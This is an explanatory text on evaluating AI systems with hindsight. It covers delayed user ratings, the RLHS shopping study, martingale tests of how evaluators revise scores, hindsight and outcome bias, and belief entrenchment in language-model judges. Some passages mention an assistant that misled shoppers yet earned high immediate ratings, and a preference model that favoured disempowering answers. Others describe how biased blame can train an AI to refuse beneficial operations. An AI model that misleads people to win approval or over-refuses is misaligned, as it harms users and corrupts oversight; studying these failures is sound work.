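The theorem applies this limit to an evaluator who picks the better of two outcomes with probability σ(βΔ). Here Δ is the difference in value, β measures how sensitive the evaluator is to it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the true difference is 1 and β is 1, an evaluator who sees the whole future picks the better outcome 73% of the time. For an evaluator who sees only 20 steps, the theorem guarantees only that the probability is between 23% and 96%, so the evaluator might pick the worse one more often than not. After 50 steps, the range is 71%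 to 75%.

The limit covers only the consequences that the evaluator hasn't yet seen. It assumes that what they have seen is true and that their preferences don't change between the start and the end. If a repair looks sound because somebody has hidden the leak, the formula doesn't apply, however many steps the evaluator sees. The limit also leaves out errors in a simulation, so if a world model gets the first 50 steps wrong, the total error could be far larger than 0.09.

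### Ratings from real use

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real-world counterpart to the shopping study. It introduces a browser extension that prompts people to rate the same chatbot conversation twice. If someone asks a chatbot for travel advice, for instance, the extension requests a rating when the conversation ends. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation in the person's email, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

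Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected a second rating for 71 of them. Trust changed between the two ratings (p = 0.045), mostly downward. Participants said they changed their minds because they had checked the advice against other sources or reconsidered their options, not simply because time had passed.

This is the same direction as in the shopping study, but the evidence is much weaker. The sample is tiny, trust was one of six qualities that people rated, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory. The 71 conversations may also be unusual, because people gave a second rating only if the software found a related event. Such an event doesn't prove that the person followed the advice.

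Larger datasets usually contain only one rating per conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used language models to classify the interactions by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a person would come away with false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments in place of their own, or hand personal decisions over to it. Interactions with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average.

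Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. In these, approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted that they later said didn't sound like them. But it was still above average when users had adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people in this situation often don't realise anything is wrong. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them.

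This fits the idea that hindsight lowers the rating of bad advice only if the person discovers that it was bad. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory after six months may rate the conversation as highly as on the first day. But the comparison is between different conversations, and nobody rated the same conversation before and after finding out. Expressions of regret were often among the signs used to identify harm, so the low ratings in that group partly result from how it was defined. The data also cover only single conversations, so they leave out anyone who regretted the advice later and never came back to say so.

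High user ratings also don't translate directly into a trained assistant's behavior. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer and supplies rewards in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and let the preference model choose the best. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as the average response.

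### When later evidence points the other way

Immediate feedback is not always too favourable. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers assigned 2,302 people to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model at the time. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. They measured participants' well-being before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later.

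About 75% of those who discussed a problem said at the follow-up that they had taken the advice. Immediately after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than the control group's, by 0.09 on the study's combined scale. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator who scored the conversations by how people felt immediately afterwards would have given personal advice a lower score because of an effect that didn't last. In the shopping study, by contrast, waiting revealed harm that the first ratings had missed.

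People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better than people who hadn't. Without a control group, an evaluator might conclude that the advice had helped. But the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies, showed the same one-point difference. People who follow suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to report improvement. Luettgau and colleagues therefore find no evidence that discussing a personal problem did more for well-being than casual conversation. Someone rating advice later may know how their life has gone and answer honestly, but still credit the AI with an improvement it didn't cause.

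Ratings can also change when evaluators have learned nothing about outcomes. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. Some of the models remembered earlier conversations or had information from a survey, and others had neither. Changes in how useful, competent and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on this personalisation. If evaluators change their scores because they have become used to the AI, their later scores aren't necessarily better estimates of whether the first day's advice was good.

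What developers measure over time also matters. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longitudinal studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Developers who treated return visits as delayed approval would conclude that the companion was improving, although asking users about enjoyment would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

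### Replications and newer systems

RLHS first appeared in 2025, and Liang and colleagues published it in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the shopping study, and no developer has publicly reported training a widely used assistant on delayed ratings from real users. The browser extension comes close to collecting the data needed for such training, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't use its ratings to train a model.

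Newer work on training in simulation gives some idea of how far the RLHS results might carry over. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to interview simulated patients, who reveal important information only if the interviewer builds rapport and asks the right questions. The study relies on simulation in a similar way to RLHS, though it doesn't test hindsight feedback. When the researchers replaced both the patients and the raters, the trained model still did better in every clinical category, but the size of the improvement changed. They conclude that simulated evaluation can show which model is better, but not by how much.

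For RLHS, this suggests trusting the direction of the simulated results more than figures such as −0.71 and 0.18. The study with 200 people independently supports that direction, since real shoppers also did better with the hindsight-trained assistant. To estimate the benefit in ordinary use, a study would need to randomly assign enough people to each kind of assistant, have them act on the advice in their own lives, and then ask them to rate it again.

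## Do people and language models revise their judgments as a martingale requires?

People and language models don't revise their judgments exactly as a martingale requires. In a large forecasting study, people changed their minds about 20% more than a martingale allows, while prices on a betting exchange came close to what it requires. Several language models drifted further towards their first opinion as they reasoned. People who know how things turned out also tend to overestimate how foreseeable the outcome was, and to think less of a sound choice that turned out badly through bad luck.

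### Testing an evaluator without knowing the truth

The usual way to test an evaluator is to wait for outcomes and check, for instance, whether 70% of the repairs scored at 0.7 were sound. With pumps, this takes five years. The martingale property permits an earlier test because it restricts how scores can change along the way. If the average revision is zero whatever the evidence so far, nothing in the earlier scores can predict it. In symbols, for any function f of the scores up to time t,

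E[ f(M_0, …, M_t) · (M_t − M_{t+1}) ] = 0.

Each choice of f gives a different test. Setting f to 1 tests whether scores drift up or down overall, as the ratings of the misleading shopping assistant did. Setting f to the previous revision tests whether falls tend to follow rises. For judgments about yes-or-no questions, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses f = 2M_t − 1, which tests whether scores tend to move back towards 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty.

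This choice of f has an intuitive meaning: someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be growing more certain. Suppose a score changes from M to M′. Its movement is (M′ − M)². The uncertainty of a score M is M(1 − M), the variance of something that equals 1 with probability M and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the reduction in uncertainty from the movement gives

(M′ − M)² − [ M(1 − M) − M′(1 − M′) ] = (2M − 1)(M − M′),

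because the terms in M′² cancel. The evaluator already knows 2M − 1 before the revision, and M − M′ averages zero, so the right-hand side averages zero too. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The same holds for a whole series of revisions, since one can add them up. If the truth eventually comes out, no uncertainty remains, and the total expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start, however many reports arrive in between.

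The pump scores pass this test. At six months, the score either rises by 0.218 or falls by 0.424, so the expected movement is 0.66 × 0.218² + 0.34 × 0.424² = 0.092, which equals the drop in average uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.148. The outcome at five years adds the other 0.148, for a total of 0.24.

An evaluator may instead treat every "good" report as proof and raise the score to 1. At six months the expected movement is then 0.167, which is too little for the apparent 0.191 fall in uncertainty. At five years, the scores of 120 pumps in every 1,000 fall from 1 to 0. Total movement is then 0.336, 40% more than the 0.24 that a martingale allows. The same mistake can therefore look like too little movement or too much, depending on whether the data include the final outcome.

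A single series of scores can be enough to raise suspicion that an evaluator isn't revising as a martingale requires. If the scores follow a martingale and start at 0.5, the expected total movement is at most 0.25, so the chance of a total above 5 is at most one in twenty. An evaluator who swings between 0.2 and 0.8 passes that limit after fourteen swings. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), a draft of the same article, proves a tighter limit of about 2.07, which the evaluator passes after six swings.

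The draft also explains what the test can't detect. It can't detect an error in a revision that starts from 0.5, because 2M − 1 is then zero. It also misses an evaluator who ignores some of the evidence, and in simulations it hardly ever detected one who started from the wrong score but updated correctly. But it does detect an error that the usual comparison with outcomes misses. Suppose an evaluator forgets each pump's earlier reports and scores it from the latest one alone. Among pumps scored at 0.7, 70% may well be sound, but the scores keep moving without the evaluator becoming any more certain.

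Random error in approval scores looks like excess movement. Error with variance σ² adds 2σ² per revision on average, so a judge whose scores vary by a standard deviation of 0.1 each time would show an excess of 0.02 per revision even if its underlying estimates were perfect. Developers can measure this error by asking a language model for the same score several times. Also, many approval scores are not probabilities. For these, expected movement equals the expected reduction in the variance of U, which can't be calculated from the score alone. But a scale with fixed ends limits the expected movement. For example, a score of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 has an expected total movement of at most (1 − 0.4) × (0.4 + 1) = 0.84.

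### Forecasters, an algorithm and a market

Augenblick and Rabin apply the test to three datasets in a draft paper. The last column shows total movement divided by total uncertainty reduction, which should be close to 1 for a martingale.

| Source of the probabilities | Data | Movement relative to uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 judgments by 3,408 people | 1.20 |
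| FanGraphs, a website whose algorithm gives each baseball team's chance of winning | 926,083 estimates from 11,753 games | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange, during sports matches | 7,422,530 prices from 286,257 events | 1.046 |

The volunteers came mainly from professional societies, research centres and alumni lists, and the organisers encouraged them to update their forecasts. Random error could explain the extra 20% only if it were implausibly large. Some people also seem to overreact consistently more than others. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Developers could therefore use an evaluator's past scores to estimate how much that evaluator tends to overreact.

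The FanGraphs algorithm's estimates moved slightly too little, possibly because it bases a team's chances on similar situations from roughly the previous ten years and the game had changed. Betfair's figure fell from 1.046 to 1.012 when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Combining many people's opinions may cancel out some of their individual overreactions, but the comparison is only suggestive because the forecasters and the gamblers were answering different kinds of questions.

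An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An evaluator with this habit would change a pump's score too much after hearing that it sounded odd, and too little after learning what an engineer found by taking it apart.

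### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how foreseeable it was. In the classic experiments, reported in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups each also read that a particular outcome had happened, but for three of these groups this was false.

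In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. As Fischhoff points out, someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that such armies are stronger than they had thought. A second experiment therefore asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The outcome should then have had no effect on their answers, but the difference was still 9.2 points. A third asked students to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points. Warnings don't seem to solve the problem either. According to *I knew it all along*, the bias persisted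 in a 1977 study by Fischhoff in which people were told about it and instructed to avoid it.

Replications have found effects of different sizes. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues that repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The catalogue lists another failed replication from 2024, though it may come from the same project.

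Hindsight bias does little harm if the evaluator only has to score the outcome. An evaluator can score a pump failure without knowing how likely it seemed beforehand. The bias matters when the evaluator judges the AI's choice, because they have to reconstruct what the AI could have known. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. If the same held for an 8% risk, it would look like about 15% after the accident, and a reasonable gamble might look careless.

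It also makes people misremember their earlier judgments. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, if they believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An evaluator who misremembered in the same way would think their scores had barely changed. To run a martingale test, developers therefore need to record each score when the evaluator gives it.

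### Outcome bias

An evaluator shows outcome bias when they know exactly how risky a choice was and still think worse of it because it went badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, point out that using outcomes to judge choices is often reasonable. If a surgeon may have known something that the evaluator doesn't, a death is some evidence that the surgeon chose badly. Such private information makes later scores useful. To isolate the bias, Baron and Hershey gave raters all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

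In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve the pain of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor goes ahead with the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

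*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people and found a much larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Each person in the replication saw only one version of the case, which is closer to how an evaluator would see a case in practice. People in the original study rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success.

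### When outcome bias distorts training

Outcome bias is unfair to a surgeon who had bad luck, but scores in proportion to the outcome still favour the better choice on average, as in the bridge example. Suppose patients who survive the heart operation gain five years of life and those who die lose ten. Scored in years, operating then averages 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 3.8, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

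Problems arise when blame is out of proportion to the loss. If the evaluator multiplies the penalty for a death by k, the average score becomes 4.6 − 0.8k, which is negative once k exceeds 5.75. The AI then learns to refuse an operation that would help most patients. A much smaller exaggeration can reverse a closer decision. If the risk of death were 30%, operating would still be slightly better than doing nothing, but a penalty 17% too large would reverse the ranking.

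Blame can also be too small, especially on a rating scale with a fixed bottom. If a successful operation is worth 5 and a death is worth −10, an operation with a 45% risk of death has a true value of 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 10 = −1.75. But if the lowest available score is −5, its average score is 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5, so the AI learns to take a risk it should avoid. Outcome bias can therefore teach either caution or recklessness, depending on how quickly blame grows with the loss.

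In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, the gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.90 when failure meant that a doctor's heart patient died, and practically zero when it meant that a foot infection didn't clear up. This hints at how blame grows but is too little evidence to estimate it, because there were only 20 raters and the infection case involved a different kind of decision.

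### Language models as judges

Many training systems use a language model as the evaluator, so the same tests matter for models. Early work tested in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property to test whether models do this by Bayes' rule. According to the summary in *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), they do not. *Martingale Score* also cites mixed results from later work, in which models handled long runs of coin flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires but did not properly update their estimates of what a user wanted over several rounds of conversation.

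He and colleagues tested how models change their minds while reasoning. As a model worked through a question, another model, GPT-4o, read each step and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the text supported a given answer. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. For a martingale it should be zero, apart from sampling error. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

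The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. Three prompts were used, giving 54 combinations in which a model reasoned alone. The slope, which relates the change in a judgment to its starting value, was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.103, the gap between a claim that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.2 widens by about 0.06 with each step of reasoning, and the effect can build up over many steps.

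Asking the models to think critically hardly helped. Across all the tests, the average slope was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with no prompt. Having two copies of a model debate a forecast worked better. None of the 18 debate slopes differed significantly from zero, though they were also estimated less precisely.

The combinations with larger slopes tended to have less accurate forecasts. This is evidence against the possibility that a positive slope arises because further reasoning corrects first answers that were too close to 0.5. If a model first gave 0.6 to claims that deserve 0.8, such a correction should make its final answers more accurate. He and colleagues did not find the same link between slope and accuracy for paper acceptances, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves inconsistent.

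The Martingale Score also can't detect a uniform change in belief. If every belief falls by the same amount, the slope is zero and the whole change appears in β₀. For example, if every shopper with the misleading assistant had lowered their rating by exactly 1.09, the score would not have detected a problem. Anyone testing a language-model judge should therefore check the average change as well as the slope.

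The main limitation for hindsight evaluation is that the models received no new outside evidence while they reasoned. A judge that becomes more confident in its first opinion as it reasons might still respond properly to an inspector's report, or it might explain the report away. He and colleagues suggest testing this next, and warn that the new evidence must not simply give the model the answer. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so developers would need to repeat the test on the model they now use as a judge.

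## Do successive judgments settle on a fixed value?

A calibrated evaluator's scores eventually settle on the best estimate available from all the evidence that ever arrives, which may differ from the true value. Two careful evaluators who see the same evidence can still settle on very different scores. If an evaluator comes to care about different things, the later scores may no longer be estimates of U.

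### Why the scores settle

Suppose the score for a pump kept falling below 0.4 and then rising above 0.6 forever. A gambler could trade a ticket worth U at a price equal to the current score, buying when the score was below 0.4 and selling once it passed 0.6. Each completed swing would earn at least 0.2. But if the scores are a martingale, every trade is at a fair price, so the gambler's average profit is zero. The gambler can lose only on a ticket left unsold at the end, which cost at most 0.4. The earnings from swings therefore average at most 0.4, so the average number of completed swings is at most 0.4/0.2 = 2, however long the series runs. This means endless swinging has probability zero, and since the same argument works for any two levels, the score must approach a single value.

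This is the idea behind Doob's proof of the martingale convergence theorem. If M_0, M_1, M_2, … is a martingale, and the average size of its values, E|M_t|, stays below some fixed number at every date, then

M_t → M_∞ with probability 1,

where M_∞ is a finite limit that can differ from case to case. The condition on size is necessary. A gambler's running total from fair one-pound bets is also a martingale, but its average size keeps growing and it never settles. Approval scores on a scale with fixed ends can't do this.

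Lévy's upward theorem, a result of the mathematician Paul Lévy, identifies the limit. If U has a finite average and M_t = E[U | evidence at t], then

M_t → E[U | all the evidence that ever arrives] with probability 1.

The limit equals U only if that evidence determines U. Suppose inspectors only ever see the outside of a pump, and 30% of unsound repairs look sound from the outside for as long as the pump runs. If 600 of 1,000 repairs are sound, those 600 and 120 of the 400 unsound ones keep getting good reports. The evaluator's score for each of these 720 repairs settles at 600/720, or 0.833, although the true value of each is either 1 or 0.

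### How long it takes

Neither theorem gives a date by which the score will settle, but the limit on total movement from the forecasting tests does cap the expected number of large revisions. For a score that starts at 0.6, the squared changes add up to at most 0.24 on average. Each change of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that sum, so the evaluator should expect at most 24 such changes in total. They could all come in the first week or after twenty years without any. A score that hasn't moved for three years may have settled, or it may not have moved because nobody has opened the pump to check.

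How quickly the score converges depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose the errors in successive inspections are independent. With the original inspector, who passes 90% of sound pumps and 30% of unsound ones, about three inspections will typically raise a sound pump's score from 0.6 to 0.95. If the inspector passed 51% of sound pumps and 49% of unsound ones, it would take about 3,200. The score converges to the truth in both cases, but only the first is fast enough to be useful to a developer.

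### When the starting beliefs exclude the truth

"With probability 1" here means according to the evaluator's own probabilities. If those probabilities rule out what is actually happening, the guarantee disappears.

*Radical Probabilism*, an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, describes someone who believes a coin is biased one way or the other when it is in fact fair. Say they consider only a 1/3 and a 2/3 chance of heads, and start with even odds. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. With a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails become equal infinitely often, and each time the next toss moves the person's probability that the coin favors heads from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3. Theygave a sequence like this no chance of happening, and their beliefs never settle even though they apply Bayes' rule perfectly.

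Considering more possibilities may not be enough to make the estimates settle. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), settles on the right value for a coin of any fixed bias. But Demski describes a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, which makes Laplace's estimate swing between roughly 1/6 and 5/6 forever. Demski leaves open whether some very general set of starting beliefs would avoid this problem in every such case.

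The evaluator may also settle confidently on the wrong value. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, describe how this can happen when people treat the reliability of their evidence as known. Suppose an evaluator is certain that sound pumps pass 90% of inspections and unsound ones 30%, but one pump keeps passing 70%. The evaluator believes no pump has that pass rate, but the record is more likely to come from a sound pump than an unsound one. The score therefore approaches 1, meaning near certainty that the pump is sound. With these figures, any pass rate above 64% has the same effect. However many reports come in, the evaluator attributes the discrepancy to chance and never considers that a new kind of faulty repair might pass 70% of the time.

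### Do two evaluators settle on the same value?

Suppose Ana starts by giving a pump a 0.6 chance of being sound and Ben gives it 0.2. Both accept that the original inspector gives a good report on 90% of sound pumps and 30% of unsound ones. After nine good reports and one bad one, Ana puts the chance at 0.9998 and Ben at 0.9986, so their different starting points make little difference.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out. Let P be Ana's probabilities and Q be Ben's, and let P_t and Q_t be their probabilities for future evidence once they have seen the evidence up to time t. The total variation distance between them is the largest disagreement over any event D:

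d(P_t, Q_t) = sup over D of |P_t(D) − Q_t(D)|.

If Ben gives positive probability to every event to which Ana does, then Ana assigns probability 1 to their forecasts merging, meaning that this distance shrinks to zero.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition, known as absolute continuity, is essentially necessary for merging, and *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem implies nothing without it. On the usual Bayesian reading, the theorem also concerns only what Ana believes will happen. Two evaluators can agree perfectly and be wrong if both have ruled out the truth in the same way.

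People can also predict the same evidence but disagree about what it means. Ana and Ben might agree that 80% of future reports will be good and still disagree about whether the pump is sound. Acemoglu and colleagues show that very slight doubts about the evidence can make such a disagreement last for ever.

Here is their model with some numbers added. Ana thinks the reports are right 80% of the time, and Ben thinks 79%. Each is almost certain that their own figure is correct to within 0.4 percentage points, but allows a one-in-a-million chance that the reports are meaningless and could come out in any proportion. Ana starts with a probability of 1/3 that the pump is sound, and Ben starts with 2/3. Over a very long run, 80% of the reports are favorable.

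This matches Ana's figure, so she becomes almost certain that the pump is sound. Ben thought that meaningful reports on a sound pump would be good at most 79.4% of the time. Over a long enough run, he can't attribute the difference to luck, so he decides that the reports are meaningless and returns to 2/3. If the proportion had been 79%, Ben would have learned the truth and Ana would have gone back to 1/3. Whatever the reports show, at least one of them fails to learn the truth, and they finish at least about 1/3 apart. Both can foresee this, but each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

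Discounting evidence that looks too strong can be sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who is deciding on a promotion and hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal would impress the president, but two thousand would make the president doubt that the journal is so selective.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the doubts. In the example above, Ben would need something like 150,000 reports before he stopped trusting them, and until then he and Ana would agree that the pump is sound. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that agreement lasts a long time whenever the doubts are small enough. Whether disagreement becomes permanent also depends on how quickly the probability of large errors in the assumed reliability falls off. In one standard version of their model, agreement is fragile if that probability falls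 off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. Evaluators often disagree about reliability by much more than one percentage point. If Ana thought the reports were right 80% of the time and Ben thought 60%, each give or take five points, and both allowed a 1% chance that the reports were meaningless, they could reach different conclusions about the pump within a few hundred reports.

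To resolve a disagreement like this, developers would have to find out what the reports mean, for instance by taking some of the pumps apart. They can't resolve it by collecting more reports of the same kind.

### When the standard changes

So far we have assumed that the evaluator is estimating one fixed quantity. But a score can also change because the evaluator has started to value something else, and we may not be able to tell from the scores alone whether the evaluator's estimate or values changed.

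Two hypothetical evaluators both score a repair at 0.6. At six months, one reads the inspector's report and moves to 0.818 or 0.176, as before. The other reads nothing about the repair but comes to care about noise or about electricity bills, and by coincidence this change moves the score to the same two values with the same probabilities. Both series of scores are martingales with the same expected movement and the same apparent fall in uncertainty, so both pass every test that uses only the scores.

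For the evaluator who read the report, the later score is a better estimate of the original U, and the mean squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.148. The evaluator whose tastes changed shows the same pattern of revisions, but the new scores have nothing to do with whether the repair was sound, so their variance of 0.092 raises the error from 0.24 to 0.332.

Some changes in the standard show up in the scores. If every evaluator gradually becomes stricter, average scores fall, and a simple test for drift will detect it. A more direct check is to ask evaluators to rescore old cases whose consequences are already fully known. Someone who scores an unopened pump lower than last year may have learned that its brand of seal tends to fail. But if the file already records five years of service, with every repair and bill, the evaluator has nothing left to learn about the outcome, so any change in the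 score beyond random error comes from a change in the standard.

People who grade language model outputs can change their standards as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who were using a tool to build automatic checks on model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise those criteria. They added new ones when they saw failures they hadn't anticipated, and reinterpreted some old ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The study was small and used the models of its day, so it shows that criteria drift occurs but not how common it is.

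When a grader becomes stricter, it is hard to tell whether they have learned something or are just tired. A grader who sees an invented quotation for the first time and adds a rule against it has probably discovered something they would have wanted all along. But someone who begins to prefer short answers after reading fifty long ones may just be tired. Both now give lower scores to answers they would have passed in the morning. If developers train on all the grades together, the order in which the grader happened to see the answers affects what the AI learns.

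### Should an evaluator defer to their future self?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should trust their own later judgments, a principle he named Reflection. In the notation of Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, it reads

Cr_0(A | Cr_1(A) = r) = r,

where Cr_0 stands for a person's probabilities now and Cr_1 for their probabilities later. If Ana learned that she would be 80% confident of something tomorrow, and learned nothing else, she should be 80% confident today. If she doesn't know what she will think, her confidence today should equal the average of what she might think, which makes her successive opinions a martingale. The tower property guarantees this for conditional expectations. Reflection goes further, because it tells Ana to treat her future opinions as if they were conditional expectations.

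Van Fraassen argued that anyone who breaks the rule will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose Ana sees an even chance that tomorrow she will be 80% confident that a pump is sound, but thinks that even then the real chance would be 50%. A bookmaker pays her 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the pump is sound, and she agrees to refund him if her confidence tomorrow isn't 80%. If it is 80%, he sells the ticket back to her for 80 cents and makes 30 cents. He also bets her 15 cents at even odds that her confidence won't be 80%, so he makes 15 cents overall whether it is or not.

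Critics found cases in which following the rule would be absurd. Briggs collects six kinds, including these:

- In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it shouldn't become 99% confident now.
- In William Talbott's, a person eating spaghetti knows they will later forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti 10% of the time. They shouldn't now give a probability of 10% to the spaghetti in front of them.
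- In Briggs's own, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university whose philosophy of belief would probably make them 90% confident that God exists. Whether they should defer to that opinion depends on whether they see the course as an education, a corruption of their judgment, or a bit of both.

Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics whose examples mostly resembled Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment. He restated the principle without relying on bets. Briggs instead adds a condition. People should obey Reflection if they are certain that their later evidence will be true and that they will respond to it by Bayes' rule. Otherwise they should correct for the error they expect:

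Cr_0(A | Cr_1(A) = r) = r − D_r,

where D_r is the average amount by which a later confidence of r would exceed what the evidence supports.

Briggs works this out for a magician, Persi, who reports the result of a coin toss. Persi has a 90% chance of knowing the result, and otherwise he guesses. If he reports heads, the chance of heads is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, but he is so eloquent that his listener will be completely certain. The expected excess in the listener's confidence is 0.05, so someone who learns today that they will be certain of heads tomorrow should be 95% confident of heads today.

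In Briggs's view, the sure loss shows only that Ana doubts her own future judgment, perhaps with good reason, and not that she is irrational. Briggs also discusses a person who expects to overestimate the evidence as much as underestimate it. This person obeys Reflection overall because the errors cancel out, not because their later opinions are reliable.

An evaluator who has forgotten evidence should defer to their earlier judgment, not their later one. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, supplements van Fraassen's forward-looking principle with a backward-looking one for forgetting and other changes for the worse. The earlier score was the better guide for the evaluator who lost the pump's good report.

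### Changing a score by thinking

An evaluator may revise a score after thinking longer about a case, without seeing any new evidence. Such a revision doesn't fit the account of scores as expectations conditional on growing evidence.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed radical probabilism, the view that people can rationally change their minds without learning any particular fact with certainty. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, shows that the martingale property still constrains such changes. Today's price for an asset must be a weighted average of its possible prices tomorrow, because otherwise someone could profit without risk. For example, if every possible price tomorrow were higher than today's, they could do so by buying the asset now.

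Skyrms applies this to two tickets. The first pays a dollar if tomorrow's probability that the pump is sound is 0.8. The second pays a dollar only if the pump is also sound. If tomorrow's probability is 0.8, the first ticket will be worth a dollar and the second 80 cents. Otherwise both will be worthless. The second ticket must therefore cost 80% as much as the first today, which is Reflection again. The argument holds regardless of why the probability changed.

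The argument depends on the bets eventually paying out. Skyrms assumes that everyone finds out the truth in the end, "perhaps on Judgment Day". Given that assumption and the standard mathematics for an infinite series of days, the probabilities are a bounded martingale and must converge. *The structure of radical probabilism*, also by Skyrms, derives both long-run convergence and the value of knowledge (the subject of Good's theorem) from the same requirement.

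Demski, too, treats convergence as a requirement of rationality. If someone's beliefs swing forever, a bookmaker can repeatedly sell them a bet and then charge a small fee to cancel it. So a person in the fair-coin example ought to notice that every rise in confidence has later reversed, and react less strongly, even if they can't think of a better explanation for the tosses. Demski is mainly interested in people and machines that can't immediately work out all the implications of what they know. More thinking helps them much as more evidence does.

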